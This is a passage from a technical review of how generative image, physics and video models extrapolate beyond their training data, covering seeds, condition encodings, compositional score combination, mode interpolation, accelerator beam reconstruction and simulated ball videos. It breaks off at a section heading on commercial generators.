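Sethi and colleagues trained the angle model ten times, changing only the random seed. Four runs extrapolated across the entire gap with an average error below 2°. Three had average errors of 8° to 15°. The other three had errors of 43° to 59°, and when asked for angles close to 0°, the point farthest from the training data, they produced X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

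Inside the training range, all ten runs performed almost identically, with an average error of 0.54° on angles between the training angles and a standard deviation of 0.01° across runs. No test inside the range could therefore have distinguished the runs that did well outside it from those that did badly. Anyone who trains a large model only once may get any of these outcomes without knowing which.

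More images didn't help. Sethi and colleagues trained on 10,000 to 80,000 images while keeping the number of training steps about the same. Accuracy outside the range went from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and from 67.7% to 73.5% for position, and it fell from 81.2% to 64.2% for angles and from 14.6% to 13.3% for counts. All of these changes are within the variation between runs. (The tests for size and position stayed closer to the training range than those in the table, and the counting images were harder to learn.)

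The additional images only repeated property values already in the data. Training on more distinct values did help. Accuracy outside the range was 68.0% when the image set covered every degree from 45° to 315°, but 14.7% when it had one angle every 30° from 45° to 285°.

### How the condition enters the model

How numbers were encoded for the model had a large effect on extrapolation. The standard model multiplies the number by a learned vector, so the code for radius 25 lies further along the same line as the code for radius 20. The sinusoidal embedding, which transformers commonly use for positions in a sequence, instead turns the number into the values of many waves with different frequencies. The fastest wave repeats every 6.3 pixels, while the slowest hardly changes over the whole range. A radius of 25 gives a combination of wave values that never occurred in training.

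| Form of the condition and of the image | Size, accuracy outside | Angle, accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Linear embedding, pixels (standard) | 51.5% | 68.0% |
| Sinusoidal embedding | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Rotary embedding, another wave-based method | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| A sentence that states the value | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Latent image, 16 tokens | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Latent image, 64 tokens | 36.1% | 18.5% |

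The sinusoidal model scores the same on size as always returning the nearest value would. The standard model receives each angle as its sine and cosine, so 359° and 1° have almost the same code, and every angle in the gap is within 45° of a training angle.

In the sentence version, CLIP, a text encoder, turned a sentence, such as one stating the radius, into a list of numbers called an encoding. Even interpolation got worse, falling from 96.8% to 13.3% for size, probably because the encoding of a sentence about 12.5 pixels need not lie between the encodings for 12 and 13.

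The last two rows concern models that generate latent images instead of pixels. A transformer reads an image as a sequence of patches, called tokens. The standard model has 1,024 tokens of 2 × 2 pixels each, while the first latent model has 16, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. Using 64 tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy on size but none on angles. At a resolution of 128 × 128, a latent model with 64 tokens matched the pixel models on size and position. Its accuracy on angles was 13.7%, against 59.6% for the pixel models, but the latent model was run only once and one of the pixel runs did almost as badly.

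No design choice improved results on all four properties. A model with 306 million weights had higher average accuracy on position and count but not on size or angles. Replacing the transformer with a U-Net, a convolutional network common in older diffusion models, raised accuracy on counts to 79.6% and lowered it on angles to 11.2%. Flow matching had lower average accuracy than the standard model on every property, and classifier-free guidance extended the range of sizes by only two radii.

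### Requests for several properties at once

Requesting an out-of-range value for one property can also reduce accuracy on another that is within range. In models that control both position and size, accuracy on size fell from 99.7% to 8.9% when only the position was out of range, but position accuracy stayed at 100% when the size was out of range.

Another kind of extrapolation is combining familiar values in a new way, such as generating a red triangle when the training data contain red squares and blue triangles. Sethi and colleagues trained models on four or eight shapes in 8 or 16 colours, always with about 15,000 images. Variety again mattered more than the number of images. Accuracy on unseen combinations was about 40% when each shape came in two colours on average, and 100% when it came in six or more.

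### Combining learned scores

When examples of a combination are missing, another approach is to learn the parts and combine their scores during sampling. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of photographs of empty rooms, $p_1$ that of rooms with a couch and $p_2$ that of rooms with a painting. A natural model of rooms with both is

$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score of the combination is $s_1 + s_2 - s_0$. A diffusion model trained on the three kinds of room can estimate all three scores, and the sampler then uses their combination.

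*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies two possible sources of error in compositional generation. They are sampling error, where the sampler does not draw from the distribution that the combined scores describe, and score-estimation error, where the learned scores are wrong. The total error is at most the sum of the two.

They measured these errors in a two-dimensional example with known answers. All the distributions are Gaussians centred at zero. The first has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, written diag(10, 1), the second is diag(1, 10), and the base $p_0$ has variance 1.1 in both directions. When Gaussian densities are multiplied, the reciprocals of their variances add, and division subtracts them. In either direction, the combination therefore has variance

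$$\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{1} - \frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{-1} \approx 5.24$$

Even with perfect scores, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and follows $s_1 + s_2 - s_0$ ends with a variance of $10 \times 1 / 1.1 \approx 9.09$. Soiffer and colleagues prove that in such Gaussian cases, the final variance comes from multiplying and dividing the variances rather than adding and subtracting their reciprocals.

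This happens because combining noised distributions is not the same as adding noise to the combined distribution. At the step where $a_t = 0.5$, each variance becomes half its original value plus 0.5. The three variances are then 5.5, 1 and 1.05, which combine to 4.36. The correct noised target has variance 0.5 × 5.24 + 0.5 = 3.12. The combined score therefore corresponds to a distribution that is too wide, so it pulls the samples inward too weakly.

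Feynman–Kac correction can fix this. It runs $K$ copies of a sample, called particles, in parallel. At each step it calculates how far the combined scores deviate from what they should be, weights the particles accordingly, duplicates those with high weights and deletes those with low ones. With $K = 1$ there is no correction. Soiffer and colleagues compared exact scores with scores a network learned from $N$ training samples. The table gives the average distance between the generated points and the true target, measured along many random directions.

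| Particles ($K$) | Learned, $N = 100$ | Learned, $N = 1{,}000$ | Learned, $N = 10{,}000$ | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 1.83 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 2.50 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 3.61 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.08 |

With exact scores, the correction removes almost all the error. The remaining 0.08 is about the difference expected between two random samples of 5,000 points from the target. With learned scores, each increase in $K$ makes the result worse. At $K = 256$, even the best-trained model has an error larger than the target's standard deviation of 2.29.

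The networks had learned the three source distributions well, but the target extends into areas where the sources have almost no data. About 65 in 10,000 target points have both coordinates more than 4 units from zero. Each of the two wide sources produces such a point about once in 77,000 draws, and the base almost never does.

### Why the correction amplifies errors

A second example, with a base of variance 1, isolates the problem. The combined scores are then exactly right at every noise level, and there is nothing to correct. Up to a factor that depends on the noise level, the correction is

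$$\lVert s_1\rVert^2 + \lVert s_2\rVert^2 - \lVert s_0\rVert^2 - \lVert s_1 + s_2 - s_0\rVert^2$$

At the point (6, 6), with no noise left, the exact scores are $s_1 = (-0.6, -6)$, $s_2 = (-6, -0.6)$ and $s_0 = (-6, -6)$. The expression comes to 36.36 + 36.36 − 72 − 0.72 = 0, which is the correct value. Suppose the first source's training data contained no points like this one, and the network returns −5 instead of −6 for the vertical part of $s_1$. The expression becomes −10.8, or +10.8 if the network returns −7. The method then keeps or deletes particles because of the network's errors.

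In the experiment, the error with exact scores stayed at 0.11 for every $K$, but with scores learned from 10,000 samples it rose from 0.39 to 2.82 as $K$ increased. It rose even though Soiffer and colleagues capped the correction at ±15 per step, which limits this kind of error. When they chose a base with variance 20, so that the target lay well inside the training data, the correction reduced the error of the same type of network from 0.096 to 0.074 at $K = 64$.

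A repeat of the test used images of rooms generated by another model. When images containing both a couch and a coffee table were common in training, using 16 particles usually produced both objects. When such images were rare, the two objects never appeared together in the samples shown, and the rooms were badly warped. Couches and paintings were easier to combine because they occupy different parts of a room.

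Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no method applied only at sampling time can efficiently solve the problem for ordinary diffusion models. Their experiments tested only one family of corrections, which sometimes helped. In another out-of-range test, with clusters of points, using 16 particles lowered the error from 3.96 to 2.17, but using more raised it again. They also found that separate models for each condition usually combined less well than one model trained on all conditions.

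### Mode interpolation

Diffusion models can also produce impossible samples without any unusual request. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. No training number was near 1.5, but some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. The researchers call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster in which examples are common.

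The true score changes sharply between two clusters, pointing to the cluster at 1 just left of 1.5 and to the cluster at 2 just right of it. By the end of sampling, its slope at 1.5 is nearly 40,000, compared with −400 inside a cluster. The network learned a much smoother curve, so a state near the midpoint may not be pushed strongly enough to reach either cluster before sampling ends. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score, no samples fell in the gaps between clusters.

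More training data and more sampling steps reduced the number of samples in the gaps between clusters. Moving the third cluster from position 3 to 4 also made samples between it and its neighbour much rarer. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. The problem grew when the researchers repeatedly trained a new model on the previous model's output. After 20 rounds, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

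The next experiment used 5,000 small images, each containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated images contained two shapes of the same kind, which makes them non-physical by the rules of this dataset. They do not appear to be averages of training images, since an average of two images would show faint shapes. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal features. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of those features, in which images with two squares lie between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the true score.

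Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It produced sharp, well-lit hands, but some had six to eight fingers and others were missing fingers. Every training hand was clearly visible, so hands hidden behind objects can't explain the failure. The experiment doesn't establish that interpolation between clusters is the cause, because nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands. The team also built a detector for such failures, which a later section covers.

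### What later work confirmed and disputed

Later experiments support the idea that smooth scores put samples in the gaps. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother in two ways, by penalising large weights and by using less training data. Both put more samples between the clusters. They also prove a lower bound on the density $p$ that a model assigns to a point at distance $\delta$ from the data:

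$$p \ge C \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

Here $C$ is the lowest density at the edge of the data, $S$ is the greatest length of the learned score and $L$ is the score's Lipschitz constant. A smoother score has a smaller $L$, which raises the lower bound on the density. But a higher bound doesn't prove that the density itself is higher, so the claim that smoothness is the cause still depends on the experiments.

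The evidence on real images is more mixed. On photographs of hands, Bhosale and colleagues found that models with larger errors in the score produced more malformed hands, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. A training penalty that makes scores less smooth reduced such failures by at most about a quarter across their datasets. Either the penalty corrects only part of the smoothing, or something else also contributes to the failures.

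One possible explanation is that a denoiser makes each part of an image plausible without making the whole image consistent. Bhosale and colleagues describe earlier work that explains garbled text in generated images this way. This would also account for extra fingers and repeated squares, since each finger or square looks right by itself. Nobody has yet run an experiment on hands that distinguishes this explanation from the smoothing explanation. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) is based on the smoothing explanation and presents a method intended to sharpen the score between clusters.

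More basically, researchers disagree about whether interpolation is a fault. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studied training points spaced evenly along a line. The exact score only leads back to the training points, but a smoothed score produces new points between them, still on the line. Chen argues that diffusion models owe their creativity to this effect. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that some interpolations are wanted, such as a mixture of attributes that no training image has.

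Smoothing is useful when the gap between two training examples exists only because the dataset is finite, and harmful when nothing real could fill the gap. For example, a hand can be half closed, but it can't have five and a half fingers. The kind of gap can't always be identified from the training images alone.

### From small models to large image generators

It is unclear how much of this applies to generators trained on billions of captioned images. The Visual Generative Lab's results partly held up when Sethi and colleagues made the images more complex. With textured backgrounds and shading, accuracy outside the training range fell from 77.3% to 56.9% for size, changed little for position and count, and rose for angles by no more than the variation between runs.

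Large generators can also fail on things that are in their training data. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real images with images that four generators produced from the same captions, using a network that breaks an image down into 32,000 visual concepts. Bird feeders and DVD discs were far less common in the generated images, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were far more common.

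Sethi and colleagues tested eight pre-trained generators by requesting red circles on a white background and arrows in one of eight compass directions. Each circle prompt specified a number of circles (one to ten), a position (one of nine) or a diameter (one of six). The tolerances were generous, at 25% for the diameter and 22.5° for the angle. The table shows the accuracy of five of the generators.

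| Generator | Position | Angle | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2% | 31.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| PixArt-α | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.0% | 31.7% |

PixArt-α and HunyuanDiT both scored 11.1% on position, which is what a generator would score if it put every circle in the same one of the nine positions. None of the eight models did better than chance on size. PixArt-α scored 31.7%, but the test has a tolerance of 25%, so a generator that always drew circles of one diameter could be right for more than one requested size.

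The researchers also measured how much the drawn diameter changed with the requested one. A generator that followed the request would have a slope of 1, but the eight generators had slopes between 0.013 and 0.076, which means the condition had saturated. Even at 0.076, raising the requested diameter from 10% to 90% of the image width widens the circle by only about 6% of the image width.

This is probably not extrapolation in the sense seen in the small models, since photographs on the internet contain round objects of every size. The difficulty may be in connecting words to sizes. The Lab's own small model had a related problem when given sentences instead of numbers. It drew every size from its training data correctly but failed on most of the sizes in between. FLUX.2 klein followed text prompts accurately for position and angle, but its circles barely changed size on request. As in the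 small models, good control of one property did not imply good control of another.

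## Autoencoders and diffusion models compared on the same problem

Scheinker's work on accelerator beams tests autoencoders and diffusion models on the same problem, with inputs that drift far outside the training data. The experiments with plates, digits and arrows in the last two sections each tested one kind of model on its own data, so they don't show which kind handles unfamiliar inputs better.

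### Fifteen views of one beam

An accelerator beam is a cloud of electrons, and six numbers describe each electron: its position ($x$, $y$, $z$), two angles of travel ($x'$, $y'$) and its energy $E$. The density of the beam is a function of these six variables. Engineers usually measure only two-dimensional views of it, such as the density over $x$ and $y$, and many of these measurements destroy the beam. The first measurement of a full six-dimensional density took about 18 hours of repeated shots, according to *cDVAE* (Scheinker, 2024).

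Six variables form 15 pairs, so there are 15 views. The task is to infer all 15 views from an image of the beam as it enters the accelerator, the beam's charge and the setting of a focusing magnet. Scheinker let all three inputs drift over 25 steps until they were far beyond the training data, ending with a beam measured six months later.

Three systems attempted the task.

- The plain autoencoder received the true inputs at every step. Scheinker, Cropp and Filippetto (2023), in *Adaptive autoencoder latent space tuning for more robust machine learning*, describe its design. The encoder compresses a 52 × 52 image and the two settings to a code of two numbers, and the decoder turns the code into 15 images of 256 × 256 pixels, almost a million values in all.
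- The tuned autoencoder is the same network, but feedback adjusts its code. The feedback compares a generated view with a measurement of the real one and moves the code to shrink the difference, using the speed-limited rule described under the theory of decoders.
- The diffusion system starts with a variational autoencoder, whose code feedback also tunes. Its decoder generates a single six-dimensional grid with 32 points along each side, which is about a billion numbers. Adding up the grid along four of its six directions gives a view of 32 × 32 pixels, and a diffusion model then sharpens the views to 256 × 256.

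### Five widths for one beam

Each variable appears in five of the 15 views. For example, the beam's horizontal width can be calculated from any view that pairs $x$ with $y$, $x'$, $y'$, $z$ or $E$. A real beam has only one horizontal width, so the five values must agree. The autoencoder's five values did not, and they moved further apart as the inputs drifted.

This is unsurprising, because the decoder produces the 15 views as separate channels and training compares each pixel with its target. The views agree on training beams because the real views do, but nothing in the network makes them agree elsewhere. If two channels both imply a width of 1.0 mm at the edge of the training data, and beyond it one width grows by 0.10 mm per step and the other by 0.15 mm, the widths after five steps are 1.5 and 1.75 mm.

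Views that come from a single grid can't disagree in this way, whatever numbers the grid contains. For example, a grid might have three variables that can each be 0 or 1, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four cells where $x = 0$ and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the four where $x = 1$. The view over $x$ and $y$ has the values 3 and 7 for $x = 0$, and 11 and 15 for $x = 1$. The view over $x$ and $z$ has 4 and 6 for $x = 0$, and 12 and 14 for $x = 1$. Both views total 10 at $x = 0$ and 26 at $x = 1$, because each total is a sum of the same four cells, added in a different order.

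This is a hard constraint, at least for the 32 × 32 views. The sharpened views keep the agreement only as far as the diffusion model follows the coarse views it starts from. The journal version, Scheinker (2025), *Physics-constrained superresolution diffusion for six-dimensional phase space diagnostics*, has "constrained" in its title where the January version had "informed".

By step 24 the diffusion system's reconstruction was also wrong, but its views still agreed with one another, whereas the autoencoder's output was both wrong and non-physical. This makes the diffusion system's failure harder to notice. An engineer could catch the autoencoder's error by comparing the five widths, without measuring anything, but the diffusion system's wrong beam would pass the same check.

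### Which of the changes helped

The diffusion system has three features that the plain autoencoder lacks: feedback, a single six-dimensional object behind all the views, and a diffusion stage. Comparing the two systems therefore doesn't establish that diffusion models are more robust than autoencoders. Each feature could be present or absent, which gives eight possible systems.

| Feedback | Single 6D object | Diffusion | Where tested |
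|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | plain autoencoder |
| yes | no | no | tuned autoencoder |
| yes | yes | yes | diffusion system |
| no | no | yes | the 2024 *cDVAE* work, on a different drift |
| yes | no | yes | the 2024 *cDVAE* work, on a different drift |
| no | yes | no | missing |
| yes | yes | no | missing |
| no | yes | yes | missing |

The toy grid shows that diffusion does not explain why the views agree. A decoder that generates the six-dimensional grid would produce consistent views even without a diffusion stage.

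Accuracy is harder to attribute to a particular component. The most useful missing system is one with feedback and the grid but no diffusion. It would be easy to test, because it is the diffusion system without its last stage. Averaging the 256 × 256 views over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels would make it possible to compare every system with the true beam at the resolution of the grid. My guess is that the diffusion stage adds little robustness, because sharpening a beam of the wrong shape doesn't correct the shape, but the current experiment doesn't test this.

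A fair test would also train each system several times, because a ranking from one run of each could change with the random seed, as it would have for Sethi and colleagues' angle models. The systems also receive different information. The plain autoencoder gets the true inputs, while the others get a measurement of the output through feedback.

In the *cDVAE* work, which fills two rows of the table, Scheinker used diffusion and feedback but no common grid. The model learned from 3,000 simulated beams, with ten magnet currents from 4.65 to 4.85 amperes and four charges from 0.25 to 1 picocoulomb. It generates one view at a time, selected by an extra part of the condition. On a wider grid of settings it extrapolated somewhat but broke down at the far edges, so extrapolation is also limited for a diffusion model without the six-dimensional object.

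How the condition encoded the view affected the results, much as the encoding of a number did for Sethi and colleagues' circles. Scheinker first labelled the 15 views with evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the network blended views whose numbers were close, even though they had little to do with each other physically. Labels of six numbers, one per variable, worked much better. The two variables in the view get a 1 and the rest get a 0, so the view over $x$ and $y$ has the label 110000.

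Another of Scheinker's diffusion models uses no feedback. It predicts a single view, over $z$ and $E$, at the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany. *Conditional guided generative diffusion for particle accelerator beam diagnostics* (Scheinker, 2024) reports an average error of 5.93% on 1,000 test images. Those images were sampled randomly from the same 36 hours as the 10,000 training images, so the test is mostly interpolation. Scheinker expects drifts over weeks or months to require feedback.

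### What the feedback can't see

Feedback corrects the view that engineers measure, and the other 14 views must become accurate as a result. Scheinker and colleagues prove that they do, under two assumptions.

The proof also assumes that the gradient of the error with respect to the code is zero only when the generated view matches the measured one. It justifies this by the error being a convex function of the view. But the decoder that turns the code into the view is nonlinear, so the error need not be convex in the code. Even a linear decoder can break the assumption. With the earlier decoder $D(z) = (z, z)$ and target (1, 3), the search stops at (2, 2), where the gradient is zero but the view does not match the target. The 2023 paper allows for errors that are not convex, provided the code starts near the best one and tracks it continuously. This condition is easier to meet when the system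 drifts gradually than when it jumps suddenly. In the January 2025 work, Scheinker lists local minima among the limits of the method.

The other assumption is that the measured view determines the rest of the beam, at least among nearby beams. Scheinker, Cropp and Filippetto illustrate how this kind of uniqueness can fail with a system that has one variable:

$$\dot{x} = -x(x-3)^2 + f\,x^3$$

Here $f$ stands for a slow change in the machine. At $f = 0.25$, every starting value between 0 and 2 moves toward 0, and every value above 2 moves toward 6. Starting values of 4 and 8 both end at almost exactly 6, so we can't tell them apart by measuring the final value. The same problem arises with a beam when two states have the same projection onto $z$ and $E$ but different horizontal widths.

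In the *cDVAE* results, feedback on the view over $z$ and $E$ never increased the error in that view, which was guaranteed because the method keeps the best code it has found. Other views sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. At one point beyond the training data, the tuned views closely matched the true ones except in fine detail, and the measured view matched best.

In *Adaptive Machine Learning with Hard Physics Constraints and Generative Diffusion*, Scheinker credits feedback with making the earlier beam models more robust and more physically consistent, but notes that they still lacked hard constraints.

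### Rebuilding unfamiliar images

Inversion, the search for a code from which a generator reproduces a given picture, is another way to compare model families, because they can all be tested on the same pictures. *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, tests inversion on three diffusion models and three generative adversarial networks. The diffusion models were trained only on photographs of faces. The pictures to reproduce were general photographs (ImageNet), sketches of the same kinds of things, simple shapes (dSprites) and quick doodles (QuickDraw).

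The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. At 20 decibels a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full brightness range, and at 30 by about 3%.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | Sketches | Simple shapes | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHInX, adversarial, faces | 27.6 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| StyleGAN-XL, adversarial, ImageNet | 26.8 | 20.9 | 24.9 | 22.7 |
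| BigGAN, adversarial, ImageNet | 23.4 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 22.2 |
| Diffusion Autoencoder, faces | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| D2C, diffusion, faces | 31.7 | 30.8 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | 31.8 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

The diffusion models score best in every row, and their scores hardly depend on the kind of picture. This evenness calls for caution, because a program that copied its input would score perfectly in every row without having learned anything about faces or doodles. All three diffusion models contain an encoder that takes the picture directly as input, whereas the codes for StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN had to be found by a search of 2,000 steps. The Diffusion Autoencoder also stores a noise image with as many numbers as the picture itself.

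Part of the gap must come from how hard StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN are to invert, even close to their training data, rather than from extrapolation. Both were trained on ImageNet, yet they scored lower on ImageNet photographs than diffusion models trained on faces.

Ramachandran and colleagues explain the result by "prior holes", regions that the generator's prior covers but where inversion never puts any codes. They argue that diffusion models have none, because adding noise eventually turns any image into a standard Gaussian. But random noise does this by erasing the image, and an image can be recovered only if its code still holds information about it. Their argument doesn't account for how much information each kind of code holds.

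### Data with holes

*Implications of data topology for deep generative models* (2024) compared a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model of similar size on three datasets whose shape is known exactly. The first contains pictures of an ellipse that rotates while its centre moves round a circle, so the data have two independent loops. The second shows a jar in every orientation. The third consists of 6,040 shapes of cyclooctane, a molecule with a ring of eight carbon atoms.

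Loops are awkward for autoencoders. A continuous encoder sends a closed loop of images to a closed loop of codes, but random draws from a Gaussian also land inside the loop. The decoder has to return something for those codes, and no real image corresponds to them. (A decoder alone could avoid the problem. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of Gaussian numbers below $z$, the formula $(\cos 2\pi\Phi(z), \sin 2\pi\Phi(z))$ wraps the line of codes exactly once around a circle. The encoder would then have to cut the circle somewhere and send neighbouring points to opposite ends of the line.)

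The variational autoencoder generated some misshapen jars and some ellipses that had lost their shape completely, while the diffusion model's ellipses were almost indistinguishable from real ones. The molecules allow a stricter check, because the carbon bonds in the data all have nearly the same length, 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.00004. The table also includes a chart autoencoder, which covers the data with several encoder–decoder pairs, like the maps in an atlas. The distances compare 3,000 generated examples with 3,000 real ones, and lower is better.

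| Measure | Variational autoencoder | Chart autoencoder | Diffusion model | Real against real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, ellipses | 2.26 | not tested | 2.65 | 2.01 |
| Distance, jars | 2.17 | not tested | 3.20 | 2.05 |
| Distance, molecules | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.389 | 0.215 |
| Average error in bond length | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.04 | – |

The diffusion model was about four times as accurate on bond lengths as either autoencoder. Its average error was still about 1,000 times the natural spread in those lengths, so all three models generated molecules that can't exist in that form.

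On the ellipses and jars, the variational autoencoder has the smaller distance, even though its pictures look worse. Squared pixel differences can favour blur. If the right image is a white pixel followed by a black one, (1, 0), a sharp image with the white pixel in the wrong place has a squared error of 2, while two grey pixels have an error of 0.5. The diffusion model ranked first on both datasets under measures based on an image-recognition network.

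The two models also failed differently when the researchers used them to change one picture gradually into another. The autoencoder followed a straight line between the two pictures' codes and produced invalid pictures in the middle. The diffusion model started from a mixture of the two noised pictures and produced valid pictures that didn't change smoothly. The researchers expect adversarial networks to have trouble with holes, as autoencoders do, but they didn't test any.

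These results came from ordinary random codes and noise. They show that a decoder can produce non-physical output without unusual input, but they provide little evidence about how either model extrapolates.

### Predicting fluids

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) trained networks to replace slow simulations of three fluids: a gas with colliding shock waves, a layer of fluid heated from below, and the gas between stars. An autoencoder compresses each state of the fluid, and a second network predicts the next four compressed states from the current one. The researchers trained this second network both as a diffusion model and as a deterministic solver, which returns a single best guess. Both versions used the same autoencoder, transformer design and training settings, so they differed only in how they made predictions.

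The diffusion version was consistently more accurate over a rollout, and its flows had more realistic amounts of fine and coarse structure. This is plausibly because the non-diffusion solver learns to predict an average. If a plume of warm fluid might rise on the left or on the right, the average is a faint plume on each side, which never occurs. The solver then takes that prediction as its next input, which is outside the range of its training data.

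But the diffusion version was already better at the first prediction, before any such drift could begin. Rozet and colleagues therefore think part of its advantage has another cause, possibly the many steps a diffusion model takes for each prediction.

The diffusion rollouts could also look plausible but be wrong. In the heated fluid, the plumes grew at the correct speed but ended up arranged differently than in the simulation. This is partly unavoidable in a chaotic fluid, because tiny differences grow until the details are unpredictable. Running the model 16 times from the same start gave a spread of outcomes that roughly matched its errors, though the spread became slightly too narrow at high compression. The solver gives the same answer all 16 times, so repeating its runs gives no indication of its error.

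The autoencoder limited both versions. It lost fine detail when it compressed the fluid simulations by factors of 48 to 1,280, and neither version recovered that detail. The diffusion model's fine detail was good when measured against the compressed and rebuilt simulation instead of the original. Stronger compression left the diffusion model's overall accuracy unchanged or improved it.

One detail of this autoencoder bears on saturation. Rozet and colleagues passed each number $z$ from the encoder through the function

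$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + z^2/25}}$$

which keeps every code between −5 and 5. Ordinary values barely change, but raw values of 50 and 100 become 4.975 and 4.994. The encoder can't send the decoder an extreme code, and the price is that two very different extreme states could receive almost the same one. The experiments don't test this, because the test simulations came from the same range of conditions as the training data. They measure how models cope with their own errors, which is a milder test than Scheinker's drift.

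### What is known for each family

The table combines these comparisons with the controlled experiments of the earlier sections. "Missing" means that none of those studies measured the failure.

| Model family | Divergence | Saturation | Wrong reconstruction | Non-physical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder or its decoder | Theory predicts straight-line growth for ReLU-type decoders; measurements on full-size decoders missing | Theory and toy searches show it; Scheinker warns of it for beams | Radhakrishnan and colleagues' networks returned training images; Giacomini and Huerta's plates were up to 60% off | Five widths for one beam; wrong bond lengths |
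| Adversarial network | Missing | Missing | Poor inversion, even of familiar images, in Ramachandran and colleagues | Samples between clusters in Salmona and colleagues' test; data with holes missing |
| Diffusion model | Pixel values far out of range under strong guidance, as Zhang found; unlimited growth missing | Circle sizes barely followed the request in Sethi and colleagues' large generators | Circles of the wrong size or in the wrong place | Extra fingers and repeated shapes in Aithal and colleagues' models; wrong bond lengths |
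| Tuned autoencoder with a 6D object and diffusion | Missing | Possible according to Scheinker; measurement missing | Wrong beam at step 24 | Coarse views agree by construction; test without diffusion missing |
| Deterministic solver in a rollout | Error grows with time in Rozet and colleagues; unlimited growth missing | Missing | Less accurate than diffusion | Less realistic flow structure than diffusion |

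## Full-scale systems outside their data: video, weather, molecules and medical images

Nobody can mark the exact limits of the training data for a model that learned from millions of internet videos or forty years of weather. To test such systems, researchers sometimes retrain them with part of the data removed, or request outputs that are rare in real data. More often they check ordinary outputs against a law of physics, but a model can fail that check without extrapolating.

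### Simulated balls at unseen speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided the problem by simulating all their training data. They trained video diffusion models with 22 to 310 million weights on 30,000 to 3 million clips of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. A model receives the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to determine the speed, and generates the other 29. A program then measures the balls' speed in the generated frames.

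Within the training range, the best constant-speed model had an average velocity error of 0.012, which is nearly perfect because the measuring program alone has an error of 0.010. With speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. The middle-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better.

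Some training sets contained only balls with speeds from 1 to 1.25 or from 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a speed between these ranges, the ball tended to speed up or slow down toward one of them, which is non-physical because nothing in the scene pushes it. Narrowing the gap mostly fixed this, as did adding a few speeds from the middle without increasing the number of clips.

For collisions, the team removed square blocks from the training data in the plane of the two balls' starting speeds. Errors stayed small in blocks surrounded by training data and became large outside the convex hull of that data. The hull is a better guide to error here than for photographs, because only two variables matter.

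Outside the range of their training data, the video models seemed to copy the nearest training case. One model trained on clips of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another trained on the same clips plus their mirror images. Given a slower ball moving right, the second model sometimes made it turn around after the opening frames.

Colour matters most in determining which training case is nearest, followed by size, then speed, then shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

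The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene in a more complex simulation contained four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. The team trained on 6, 30 or 60 combinations and tested on ten others. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos implausible after training on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The number of training clips also rose, from 0.6 million to 6 million, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of data volume.

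### Falling balls in commercial and open generators

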